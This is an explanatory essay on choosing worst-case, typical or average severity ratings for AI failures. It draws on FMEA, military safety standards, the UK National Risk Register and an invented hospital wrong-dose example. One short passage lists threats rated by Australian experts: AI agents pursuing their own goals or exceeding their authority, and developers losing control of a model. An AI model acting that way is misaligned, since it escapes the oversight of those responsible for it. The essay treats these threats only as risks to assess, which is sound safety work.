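# Choosing a reasonable worst-case severity for AI failures in their deployment context

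## What a severity rating is, and four ways to set one

A severity rating records how bad the harm would be if a system went wrong in a particular way. American military engineers began to analyse failures like this in the late 1940s. The practice later spread to aviation, cars, food and hospitals, and assessors of AI systems now use it too. Likelihood is the chance that a stated outcome happens within a stated period or number of uses. Assessors rate severity and likelihood separately, then combine them into a level of risk.

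Almost every failure has more than one possible outcome. A wrong answer from a medical chatbot may have no effect, or it may lead to a death. An assessor who can give only one rating has to decide which outcome to rate, and that decision can move the same failure from the bottom of a list of problems to the top. A common choice is the reasonable worst case, which is the most severe outcome that is plausible in the deployment context, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The deployment context means the tasks, users, access, scale, surroundings and human checks that the assessor expects when the system is in use.

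### From hazard to harm

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, quotes its definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Harm covers injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. "Failure mode" comes from engineering and means a specific way in which a system can go wrong, such as writing a wrong drug dose. A strong painkiller is a hazard even in a hospital where nobody makes mistakes, while writing too high a dose is a failure mode that can lead to a patient being given too much of it.

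ISO 14971 also lists incorrect information as an example of a hazard, which often confuses people because information doesn't harm anyone directly. Someone has to read the wrong dose, believe it, and give or swallow the drug. Many failures of AI systems that write text likewise lead to injury only through at least one human act. Each such act is a place for a safeguard, meaning any measure, including human review, that prevents a failure or limits its harm.

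One harm can also lead to another. Too much of a blood thinner can cause a bleed in the brain, and the bleed can leave the patient paralysed. The Johner Institute points out that both count as harms under the ISO definition, so the manufacturer has to choose which one to enter in the risk table. That choice also changes the probability, since only some of the patients who bleed end up paralysed. Severity and likelihood are separate ratings, but they have to describe the same outcome, which some standard methods make easy to forget.

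### An invented hospital example

The following example is invented, numbers included. An AI assistant in a hospital system drafts 2,000,000 discharge summaries a year, the documents that tell patients and their doctors what to do after a hospital stay. One summary in 10,000 contains a wrong dose, which makes 200 a year. Pharmacists catch 90% of these, so 20 errors a year reach patients, with these results:

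| Outcome for the patient | Share of errors that reach patients | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 80% | 16 |
| Temporary injury | 14% | 2.8 |
| Lasting injury | 5% | 1 |
| Death | 1% | 0.2 (one every five years) |

Put differently, one summary in ten million leads to a death.

The figures describe the assistant in its deployment context and would change if that context changed. Without the pharmacists, all 200 errors would reach patients, and if the same share of errors reaching patients were fatal, two patients a year would die instead of one every five years. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports that participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophic failure in another. One of their examples is a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home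 of a person who needs assistance. A separate question is where the context ends, for example whether it includes a relative who borrows the patient's pills.

### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with classes of severity along one side and classes of likelihood along the other, and each cell gives a level of risk. The *Safety assessment code matrix* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, is a typical example, adapted from a matrix of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its severity classes are minor, moderate, major and catastrophic. Its likelihood classes range from "frequent" (perhaps several times in one year) to "remote" (sometime in five to thirty years). Each cell has a score from 1, the lowest risk, to 3, the highest.

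The wrong dose fits into this grid in more than one place. If the assessor enters the outcome "no injury", severity is minor and likelihood is frequent, at 16 cases a year. If the assessor enters "death", severity is catastrophic and likelihood is on the border between "uncommon" and "remote", at one case in five years. Both entries describe the same failure mode correctly. It would be wrong to combine the severity of a death with the frequency of the wrong dose itself, because that would mean every wrong dose at the hospital kills.

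Under the Betsy Lehman Center's rule for incidents that have already happened, staff rate an actual adverse event by the patient's true condition and a near miss by a reasonable "worst case", so an interrupted suicide attempt counts as catastrophic. An assessor who rates a failure before deployment has no true condition to look up and has to choose among hypothetical outcomes.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

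Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for going through a system part by part, or a process step by step, and asking what could go wrong, why, and with what effect. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) is the classic American version. The analyst defines the system, lists its failure modes, and puts each one into a severity category. Category I (catastrophic) covers failures that may cause death or the loss of a weapon system. Category II covers severe injury or major damage, category III covers minor injury or minor damage, and category IV covers failures that cause only unscheduled maintenance or repair.

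Here the analyst must rate the worst potential consequence, so the choice among outcomes is explicit. The invented wrong dose would go into category I because 1% of cases end in death. Category I covers failures that "may cause" death, and the Johner Institute tells device makers to avoid this kind of wording. It rejects classes such as "potentially fatal", arguing that they mix likelihood into severity.

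The military procedure deals with likelihood in a second step, the criticality analysis. Where failure rates are available, the analyst computes a criticality number for each failure mode:

$C_m = \beta \, \alpha \, \lambda_p \, t$

In this formula, $\lambda_p$ is the part's failure rate, $\alpha$ is the fraction of those failures that take this particular form, and $t$ is the operating time. Their product is the expected number of times the failure mode occurs. $\beta$ is the probability that the failure mode, once it occurs, leads to the outcome in the severity category. It is 1 for an actual loss, between 0.10 and 1 for a probable loss, and above zero but no more than 0.10 for a possible loss.

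The standard excludes software, so it applies to the hospital's assistant only by analogy. The assistant writes 200 wrong doses a year. A tenth of them reach patients and a hundredth of those kill, so $\beta$ for death is 0.001 and the criticality number is 0.2 deaths a year, the figure in the table above. Including $\beta$ ensures that severity and likelihood refer to the same outcome. Where failure rates are missing, the Department of Defense allows a qualitative method, in which the analyst assigns the failure mode one of five probability levels and places it directly in a matrix. This method omits $\beta$, so the matrix pairs the worst consequence with the frequency of the failure mode, which for the hospital is a thousand times the frequency of death.

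Civilian versions of FMEA usually work with scores. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017), a hospital team gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

risk priority number = occurrence × detection × severity

Occurrence is the likelihood of the failure mode. A higher detection rating means the failure is harder to detect, with 10 for a failure that is most likely to go unnoticed. The product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings lies between 1 and 1,000.

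The toolkit defines the severity score in two different ways. In the instructions, severity is the likelihood that the failure mode, if it occurs, will cause severe harm. In the blank template, a 10 stands for the "most severe effect". Suppose a team scores the wrong dose 3 for occurrence and 2 for detection, since the pharmacists catch nine in ten. Only 6% of the errors that reach patients lead to lasting injury or death, so under the instructions severity might be 1, and the product is 6. Under the template, a team thinking of death enters 10, and the product is 60 for the same failure in the same hospital.

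The toolkit's own worked example, on dispensing medication, shows how little a finished worksheet reveals about this choice. Four rows list practically the same effect: the patient may receive an incorrect medication, an incorrect dose, or a dose by the incorrect route. Their severity scores are 1, 5, 7 and 8. There may be good reasons for the differences, since an error in drawing a dose from a large vial could well be more dangerous than a first dose that a nurse gives before the pharmacist has reviewed the order. But the worksheet has no column for the injury the team had in mind, so a reader cannot reconstruct the reasons.

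Defining the steps of a severity scale more exactly helps with part of the problem. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a study at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital, uses a scale from ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation. On that scale, a failure that nobody notices and that affects nobody scores 1, and one that may put the patient in hospital or lengthen the stay scores 3. Two assessors who both picture a readmission will probably agree on the 3, but they can't use the scale to decide whether a readmission is the outcome to picture.

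Multiplying the scores has also drawn criticism, because it treats a 10 as twice as bad as a 5 when the scores are only ranks. It can also give very different failures the same total. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's example, theft of narcotics by staff has severity 10 and occurrence 5, while mistakes with discontinued or changed prescriptions have severity 5 and occurrence 10. With equal detection scores, both come to 250. Partly for such reasons, the car industry's 2019 handbook moved to an "action priority" that gives severity the most weight. In the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*, teams read a hazard score from a matrix. With either method, someone still has to choose an outcome and then enter its severity.

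### FMEA for machine learning

Engineers have applied the method to AI in two ways. Some analyse the trained model as if it were a component, as Salay and colleagues did in 2019 with a classification model for automated driving. Others analyse the process that produces the model. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides machine-learning development into eleven steps, from the first request for data to the analysis of feedback after deployment, and lists failure modes and remedies for each. For instance, a late data request can leave a model with outdated training data, such as data from before a change of season. The paper's remedy is to write limits on season, place or weather into the request.

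A failure at that stage is many steps removed from any injury, so its severity is harder to score. Stale data might slightly reduce a self-driving truck's accuracy on snowy roads, or it might contribute to a fatal crash, but process FMEA still requires a single severity score for the failure.

Medical devices with AI components raise the same difficulty. Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, gives fairly concrete advice on two of the three scores. Occurrence should come from validation data, so a model with 94% accuracy has a failure rate of about 6%. Detection scores should typically be between 6 and 10 because AI failures are often silent. For example, a model's accuracy might fall from 94% to 87% over six months without triggering an alert. On severity, Ranjith advises manufacturers to rate the impact on patients and be explicit about the affected populations,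 but doesn't specify which impact to rate.

### What the ratings decide

The most direct use of a rating is to decide which problems to fix first. Under the Department of Defense's procedure, contractors must first try to eliminate category I and II failure modes. If they cannot eliminate them or control them to an acceptable level, they must present alternative controls to the buyer. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement tells teams to start with the ten highest risk priority numbers and suggests tracking the total over time, perhaps with the goal of halving it.

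Ratings also affect decisions about safeguards and release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. An organisation decides beforehand how much risk it will accept, then compares the assessed risk with that standard. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and reassesses until the risk is acceptable. It can then release the product, sometimes with limits, such as to a small group first or only through the developer's own servers. Ziosi and colleagues report that, in practice, developers of the most advanced AI models rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do. Some companies don't release a model that crosses such a threshold, while others apply stricter safeguards.

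The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers choose the form of a risk estimate. They may give a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or a probability distribution. Choosing a single word or matrix entry always involves deciding which outcome to rate.

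That decision could matter a good deal in the invented hospital. If managers treat the wrong dose as a fatal failure, they may hold back the assistant until a second check is in place. If they treat it as a failure without injury, they may rank it below summaries that arrive a day late.

### Four answers

An assessor can rate the severity of the wrong dose in four ways. The first is to rate the worst plausible outcome, or reasonable worst case, which UK emergency planners also use. Here that is death if one in a hundred of the errors that reach patients is enough to count as plausible, and lasting injury if it is not. The second is to rate the typical or average outcome. Typical-case severity is the severity of the most common outcome, here "no injury", while an average weights every outcome by its share. The third is to rate the theoretical maximum severity, which is the worst possible outcome,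 however unlikely. This might be hundreds of deaths if the assistant repeated one fatal error across thousands of summaries and the pharmacists missed it every time. The fourth is to report the whole range of outcomes (80% no injury, 14% temporary injury, 5% lasting injury and 1% death), together with the 20 errors a year to which those shares apply.

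## The case for rating the worst plausible outcome

The best reason to rate the reasonable worst case is that people mostly rate severity to help them prepare, for example by adding a check or holding back a release. The usual outcome is a poor guide to preparation because many failures usually hurt nobody. In the invented hospital, a wrong dose usually does no harm, so a team that planned only for the usual result would not prepare for a dose that injures a patient.

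A worse outcome may also need a different kind of preparation. Most power cuts are short and local, as the UK government notes in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and a household can get through one with a torch. A failure of the whole national network would also quickly take down water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications, so the government advises critical sites to keep backup generators in working order. Someone who planned only for ordinary power cuts might not think to buy a generator.

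If assessors rate the greatest possible harm, most failures end up in the top severity class, because an assessor can nearly always make a scenario worse by adding another missed check or another batch of patients. Those ratings don't help anyone decide what to fix first. Excluding barely possible outcomes helps assessors distinguish failures by severity and keep spending in proportion.

Rating the reasonable worst case also requires less data than rating the average, which depends on how often each outcome occurs. Engineers generally can't quantify the probability of an accident early in a design, according to the US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), which accepts ratings of severity alone at that stage. Teams that deploy AI are often in a similar position. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public-sector projects, mentions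 the lack of historical data as a difficulty in estimating likelihood. An assessor without data can still consider which outcomes are plausible, though this is also hard because it concerns the rarer outcomes, for which there is the least evidence.

### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government uses this approach for national risks. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the UK, and contains 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the government defines as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The scenario for river flooding, for example, is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

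In a planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials agree on the scenario before departments receive a spreadsheet for entering its likelihood and impacts. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, defines likelihood as the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. Severity and likelihood therefore describe the same event, which many FMEA worksheets do not ensure.

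The period is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, and five years for everything else. The UK government gives the reason that malicious threats can change much more quickly. Both scales run from 1 to 5:

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant |
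| 5 | above 25% | catastrophic |

The impact score covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences across these dimensions largely determine the score. Under the 2023 method, departments scored each dimension from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combined the seven scores into one. Considering several dimensions helps avoid defining "worst" too narrowly. For example, an attack on a payment system might do enormous economic damage without injuring anyone.

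One scenario can't always represent a whole risk, so the Cabinet Office adds others where the impacts would differ substantially or planners would need to prepare quite differently. Flooding, for example, has separate entries for the coast, rivers and surface water. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the entries. In 2023, each score also had a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the score and outside events that might change it.

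The definition excludes "highly unlikely extremes" but sets no threshold for them. The UK government calls a total failure of the electricity network "highly unlikely", yet it still includes a national power outage as a catastrophic risk. Officials have evidently decided that this event is plausible enough to plan for. That may well be sensible, but they couldn't have decided it from the wording alone, and an assessor who borrows the definition also needs some view of how unlikely is too unlikely.

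The government divides risks into acute ones, which are distinct events such as fires or floods, and chronic ones, which do their damage gradually over many years. It counts AI as chronic, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method. AI still affects the register's entries for acute risks, because the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks interact with it or make it worse. For example, AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks and allow less skilled people to carry them out.

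The register's method suits many failures of individual AI products better than this classification might suggest. A wrong dose that harms a patient has a clear beginning and end, much like a fire. A slow decline in pharmacists' skills caused by their trust in the assistant would be harder to fit into the method.

### "Worst credible" in American military standards

System safety, the discipline of preventing accidents in complex equipment throughout its life, has a similar idea. Its best-known American standard is MIL-STD-882, whose wording on severity has changed between editions. The standard calls an accident a "mishap" and a condition that can lead to one a "hazard". The relevant editions are the US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977, edition A), *MIL-STD-882C* (1993, edition C), the 2000 text already mentioned (edition D), and *System Safety* (2012, edition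 E).

| Edition | What severity describes | What probability describes |
|---|---|---|
| A (1977) | the "worst potential" consequence that could ultimately occur | the hazard |
| C (1993) | the "worst credible mishap" | the hazard |
| D (2000) | the "most reasonable credible mishap" | the mishap |
| E (2012) | the "magnitude of potential consequences of a mishap" | the mishap |

Edition C comes closest to the reasonable worst case. The word "credible" lets the analyst exclude far-fetched outcomes, and "worst" prevents the analyst from rating the usual outcome instead. Edition D's phrase "most reasonable" is more ambiguous. It could mean the worst accident a reasonable person would expect, or the likeliest of the credible ones. In the hospital, the first reading might give a death and the second a temporary injury. The phrase is also only part of an appendix's description of the severity categories.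 According to a briefing published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, edition D had no definition of severity and edition E added one.

Anyone who cites MIL-STD-882 for "worst credible" is citing a phrase from 1993. The 2012 definition, in edition E, contains neither word. The analyst chooses a severity category by identifying the potential for death or injury, environmental damage or financial loss, and the top category covers anything that "could result in" death. Taken literally, this puts nearly every medication error in the top category, however unlikely death is. Edition E accounts for likelihood in the probability rating, so a catastrophic mishap is a medium risk if it is "improbable" and a high risk if it is "frequent".

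The change in the last column may matter more in practice. Under edition C, an analyst pairs the severity of the worst credible accident with the probability that the *hazard* arises, which is much the same mismatch as in the qualitative method of the 1980 procedure. Editions D and E define severity more vaguely, but they use the probability of the mishap, so both ratings now apply to the mishap itself.

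### Guidance and estimates for AI

The UK government's September 2026 toolkit for AI projects partly adopts worst-case rating. Teams score each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. If a risk has several possible outcomes, teams should weight them and calculate an overall impact, or else "use the highest impact score".

These options can give very different scores. Suppose the hospital's team scores no injury as 1, temporary injury as 2, lasting injury as 4 and death as 5. Weighting the scores by each outcome's share gives 1.33, while taking the highest gives 5. The toolkit also encourages teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, "however unlikely they may seem". That is good advice for brainstorming, but if the team then takes the highest score without first removing the far-fetched scenarios, it has rated the greatest possible harm.

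The likelihood score has to describe the same outcome as the severity score. At least one wrong dose will almost certainly reach a patient within a year, which scores 5, while there is about an 18% chance of at least one death, which scores 2. A team that rates the death should therefore multiply a severity of 5 by a likelihood of 2 to get 10, not the maximum of 25.

An Australian project has tried to place AI threats on the UK's national scale. In the *AI Legislation Stress Test*, which the campaign group Australians for AI Safety announced in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), 64 experts in AI and public policy assessed five threats:

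- AI agents that people rely on although they are incompetent or untrustworthy
- AI agents that pursue goals of their own or exceed their authority
- misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
- easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons
- developers' loss of control over a model

*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), by two people behind the project, summarises the results. The experts estimated how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in economic cost) in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it occurred. Access to dangerous capabilities ranked highest, with a 40–50% likelihood and an expected annual toll of 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage. Loss of control had a 10–20%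 likelihood. The article rates it as comparable to a pandemic on the UK's risk scale and places all five threats above attacks on public transport.

This is a useful experiment, but the comparison is rougher than it looks because the two methods use different likelihoods. The British method uses the likelihood of the worst-case scenario itself, while the Australian method uses the likelihood of any harm above the threshold. The chance of ten or more deaths is at least as high as the chance of several hundred, so pairing the likelihood of the smaller harm with the severity of the larger one makes a threat look worse than it would under the British method.

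The time periods differ too. The UK would treat a biological or cyber attack as malicious and assess it over two years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 40–50% over five years would be about 18–24% over two. That alone would lower the top-ranked threat's likelihood score from 5 to 4. It would still be a very serious risk, and the experts may have been right to rank it first of the five, but its position relative to the British risks is less certain than that ranking.

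### Choosing the outcome step by step

British and American practice together suggest a workable procedure for a single AI failure:

1. Name the failure.
2. Fix the deployment context.
3. Trace the consequences through to the harm.
4. List the outcomes by type of harm.
5. Discard outcomes that need conditions the context rules out, or highly unlikely coincidences.
6. Take the worst that remains.
7. Record the reasons and what would change them.

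For the hospital, a good name for the entry is "the assistant writes a wrong dose in a discharge summary". "The assistant is unreliable" is too broad because it also covers late summaries and misspelled names. "The assistant writes a fatal dose" is too narrow because it sets the severity before anyone has assessed it. If the team finds that wrong doses of blood thinners and of skin creams cause very different harms, it can split the entry in two, much as the UK does with floods.

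The description of the context should be specific enough for a colleague to disagree with it. The US Department of Defense wants analysts to consider the intended use, the operating environment, the points where people interact with the system, and the users' knowledge and skills. Here, the assistant drafts 2 million summaries a year for patients going home, many of them with strong drugs. A pharmacist checks each draft. The assistant can write text but can't order or dispense anything, so its affordances (what the deployment lets it do) are few.

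The team then traces the wrong dose from the draft to the patient. A pharmacist misses it, the patient's doctor copies it into a prescription, and the patient takes too much of a blood thinner at home. The patient may have a brain bleed, which may be fatal. A dose that is too low needs a separate analysis, because it can allow a clot to form.

Few hospitals need all seven of the UK's dimensions, but more than one is worth considering. Harm to patients' health could range from no injury to death. The worst outcome for the service might be that managers switch the assistant off for a week after a serious error, leaving staff to write about 38,000 summaries by hand. There may also be compensation to pay, and some patients may stop trusting their instructions. In this case the harm to health is clearly the worst, but the ranking might differ for a failure that exposed patients' records.

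The fifth step does most of the work:

| Possible outcome | What it would take | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One patient dies of a wrong dose | A pharmacist misses the error, and it is one of the 1% that kill | Keep |
| A patient dies after the assistant orders a drug by itself | Access to the ordering system, which the assistant doesn't have | Discard, because the context rules it out |
| Hundreds die from one error repeated in thousands of summaries | Pharmacists miss the same error every time | Discard, unless the misses have a common cause |

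Pharmacists regularly miss errors, so their checks don't justify discarding the first outcome. A safeguard removes an outcome from the list only if it makes that outcome practically impossible; otherwise it lowers the likelihood. Under the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard, no amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can move an accident into the "eliminated" class. Many AI products rely on a person to catch mistakes, and assessors of those products could usefully adopt the same rule.

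The third outcome needs more thought because pharmacists may not miss errors independently. If they do, the chance that the first ten copies of an error all get past them is one in ten billion, and a single catch should be enough to raise the alarm. But this calculation fails if the pharmacists check doses against a reference table that contains the same mistake. Counting how many separate things must go wrong is often easier than estimating a probability. Under optional conditions in the 2000 standard, the US Department of Defense accepts certain safety-critical designs without further analysis if an accident would require at least three independent failures or human errors. Assessors can use the same approach if they check that the failures are independent.

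The worst remaining outcome is the death of a patient about once every five years. The team still has to choose a suitable scale. One death is "catastrophic" under MIL-STD-882, but the Australian experts' "moderate" harm began at ten deaths, so a national scale would rate the hospital's problem very low.

The rating affects which safeguards are adequate. For hazards in the top two categories, the US Department of Defense advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A line at the top of each summary telling doctors to check the dose would therefore not be enough. The pharmacists' review is also a procedure, so the hospital should look for a safeguard built into the software, such as a block on any dose above a safe maximum.

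Finally, the team writes down how it got there. A short entry is enough:

> The worst plausible outcome of a wrong dose in a discharge summary is death from an overdose of a blood thinner after a pharmacist misses the error. This is expected about once in five years. This assessment is based on the assumptions that a pharmacist checks every draft and that the assistant cannot order drugs. It should be reassessed if either changes, if the software begins to block high doses, or if pharmacists start to miss the same errors for the same reason.

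The last sentence of the entry is easy to skip but probably the most valuable, because AI products change so often. The UK government suggests reassessing risks when the underlying model changes. Edition C of the military standard was stricter. If a contract cited the standard without further detail, the US Department of Defense gave the contractor one working day to report by phone any change of one level in severity or probability. Ratings can also change after closer analysis. In 2026, the UK government raised its impact rating for a water supply failure to catastrophic after further analysis suggested much greater effects on essential services than it had expected.

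### When people read the scenario as a prediction

A common objection is that people will mistake the worst case for a forecast. Managers who see "death" beside the assistant's name may conclude that it is likely to kill someone and cancel a project that does more good than harm. Staff may also stop believing the ratings after several years without a death.

The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which applies a similar method to threats to health, describes its scenarios as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". The 2026 register gives its scenario for a future pandemic a likelihood of 5–25% over five years, so on the government's figures there is at least a 75% chance that it won't happen in that time.

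A disclaimer in the introduction doesn't help someone who sees only the word "catastrophic" copied into a slide. Keeping the likelihood in the same cell as the severity works better, because the hospital's entry then always reads "death, about once in five years". A note beside it can give the usual result, which is no harm in four out of five errors that reach patients. These additions leave the rating unchanged but make it much harder to mistake for a forecast.

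The reasonable worst case is the wrong figure for questions that call for a forecast. If the hospital's finance director asks how many patients may claim compensation for lasting injury or death next year, the answer is the expected number, about 1.2. But when deciding whether to pay for a dose limit in the software, the director should consider the possible death, even in a year when nobody is likely to die.

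## The case for rating the typical or average outcome

One reason to rate the typical outcome is that managers can check the rating against what happens. In the invented hospital, 20 wrong doses reach patients each year. If the hospital predicts that four in five of these errors will do no harm, it can compare that prediction with 20 cases after one year and 100 after five. If it rates wrong doses as fatal and nobody dies for five years, managers can't tell whether the rating was too high. Even if 1% of the errors that reach patients are fatal, there is about a 37% chance of five years without a death.

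People may also agree more easily about what happened than about what might have happened. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders read reports of 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or might have. Their agreement was 0.73 on the category of harm and 0.58 on whether to flag a plausible worst case, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is only weak support, because the two figures are different statistics and naming a type of harm is easier than rating its severity.

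Worst-case ratings can also create ties by putting many failures in the top class, much as ratings of the greatest possible harm do. Computer security has the same problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives software weaknesses a severity score of up to 10, and analysts often treat everything above a fixed score, such as 7.0, as urgent. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) criticises such cut-offs as imprecise when many weaknesses exceed them. A team that can examine only a fixed number of weaknesses must then break the ties, which is one of the problems that *Ties at the Top* (2026) studies.

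Many of the hospital's failures would also get the same worst-case rating. Suppose the assistant sometimes leaves out a patient's allergy, and that 3% of these omissions kill the patient, 10% cause a temporary injury and the rest cause no harm. The worst plausible outcome is death, as it is for a wrong dose, but the average omission is clearly more harmful than the average wrong dose.

Someone who prefers worst-case ratings can fairly reply that likelihood distinguishes two failures with the same severity rating, since an omission is three times as likely to kill. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) supports rating severity and likelihood separately, because a software weakness may have a high severity score and a low predicted chance of attack. But the reply works only if the likelihood scale is fine enough to separate 1% from 3%, and the broad classes of a risk matrix may not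 be.

### The most common outcome and the average

"Typical" and "average" sound alike, but they can give very different ratings. The typical outcome of the wrong dose is no injury, whereas an average needs a number for every outcome. Suppose the hospital chooses 0, 1, 10 and 100:

| Outcome | Share of errors that reach patients | Harm score | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 80% | 0 | 0 |
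| Temporary injury | 14% | 1 | 0.14 |
| Lasting injury | 5% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Death | 1% | 100 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 1.64 |

Deaths make up 1% of the cases but contribute 61% of the average score. With the same scores, the missing allergy averages 3.10, nearly twice the average for the wrong dose.

The most common outcome is a poor measure of severity, though it's easy to establish from a few cases. If every patient who is now injured died instead, the hospital would have four deaths a year rather than one every five years. The most common outcome would still be no injury, but the average would rise from 1.64 to 20. The stronger version of this view therefore uses averages. The typical case is better suited to routine questions, such as how much staff time to set aside for errors that turn out to be harmless.

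But the average depends heavily on the scores. Scoring a death at 100 makes it count as much as ten lasting injuries. If the hospital thinks a death is worse than that and scores it at 1,000, the average becomes 10.64 and deaths make up 94% of it. With the UK toolkit's earlier scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5, which are only ranks, deaths make up less than 4%.

### R-BED and the three parts of an average loss

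A recent framework shows how to build an average from evidence. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, sets out a method for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system. Part of it is a formula for the average loss from one kind of failure:

$E[L] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F) \times E[S \mid H, F]$

$P(F)$ is the chance that the failure occurs in one use of the system. $P(H \mid F)$ is the chance that the failure leads to harm after the safeguards have acted, and $E[S \mid H, F]$ is the average severity of that harm when it occurs. All three depend on how the organisation has deployed the system, including its tools, permissions and human checks.

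In the hospital, each summary has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a wrong dose. One wrong dose in ten gets past the pharmacists, and one in five of those injures the patient, so a wrong dose has a 2% chance of causing harm. The average severity is 8.2 among injured patients but 1.64 among all patients who receive a wrong dose, so an assessor who reports an "average severity" should say which one it is. Multiplying the chance of a wrong dose, the chance that it causes harm and the average severity among injured patients gives 0.0000164 points per summary, or 32.8 points a year.

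Each factor needs its own evidence:

- For the chance of failure, the hospital needs tests on the kind of summaries the assistant will actually write. If a test finds no errors, the number of trials still limits the conclusion. By Srivastava's calculation, 2,995 independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.
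- For the chance of harm, the hospital has to start from failures and see what gets through. It could plant wrong doses in drafts and count how many the pharmacists catch on a normal working day. Srivastava gives no credit for human review until someone has measured it under such conditions.
- For severity, the hospital needs evidence about what happens to patients. Tests of the model can't supply this.

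Severity also has to be on a scale where twice the number means twice the harm, such as money or hours of lost service. The hospital's points meet this requirement only if its managers would accept ten lasting injuries as equal to one death. Where no such scale exists, Srivastava recommends giving the probability that harm reaches a stated level. At the hospital, the probability of lasting injury or worse is 6 in 10 million per summary, which works out to 1.2 patients a year.

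Looking at the severity factor alone is a mistake because it can rise even as a system becomes safer. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, a limit enforced outside the model cuts the chance that a failure does harm from 80% to 1%. Average loss falls from 1.92 to 0.028, even though average severity rises from 60 to 70 because the remaining harms are the larger ones. Similarly, if a new check in the hospital prevented every temporary injury and nothing else, average severity among injured patients would rise from 8.2 to 25, although the hospital would be safer.

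The three-part formula comes from earlier work, which Srivastava credits. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses it to study how automation affects losses, assuming that automation doesn't change how often the system fails. In one example, a hypothetical lender handles 1,000 applications a month, with failures in 3% of them and an average loss of $50,000 when a failure does harm. If 85% of failures go through unchecked, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, the expected loss falls to $225,000, so review costing $100,000 a month is worth paying for. A worst-case rating can't show this, because the worst single loss may be the same with and without the reviewers.

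Srivastava and Sah's other main example shows how an average can go wrong. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software update. They divide this loss by an estimated maximum of $500 million and by an automation level of 0.9, and conclude that the chance of failure was about 98%. But $440 million is what one failure cost, not an average over many updates, so we can infer very little from it about how often such updates fail.

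Another practical advantage of averages is that they can be added. The hospital can add the expected yearly harm from wrong doses to that from missed allergies, even if the two tend to happen together, as long as it doesn't count the same injury twice. It can't add worst cases this way, because they may never occur in the same year. R-BED remains untested, and Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about its usefulness for others to examine.

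### What the MIT AI Incident Tracker records

An assessor without their own data may turn to public records of past harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker's ratings cover 13 categories of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic".

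A language model rates the harms. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version with ten categories. The model first summarised the reports and listed the harms, then rated each harm in a separate step without access to the reports' commentary, because the commentary had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Mylius also warns that a level in one category isn't equivalent to the same level in another.

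Human ratings are not a very firm standard either. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only "fair" (0.31). Several models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least that well. A realised outcome is easier to check than an imagined one, but rating it from news reports still takes a good deal of judgement.

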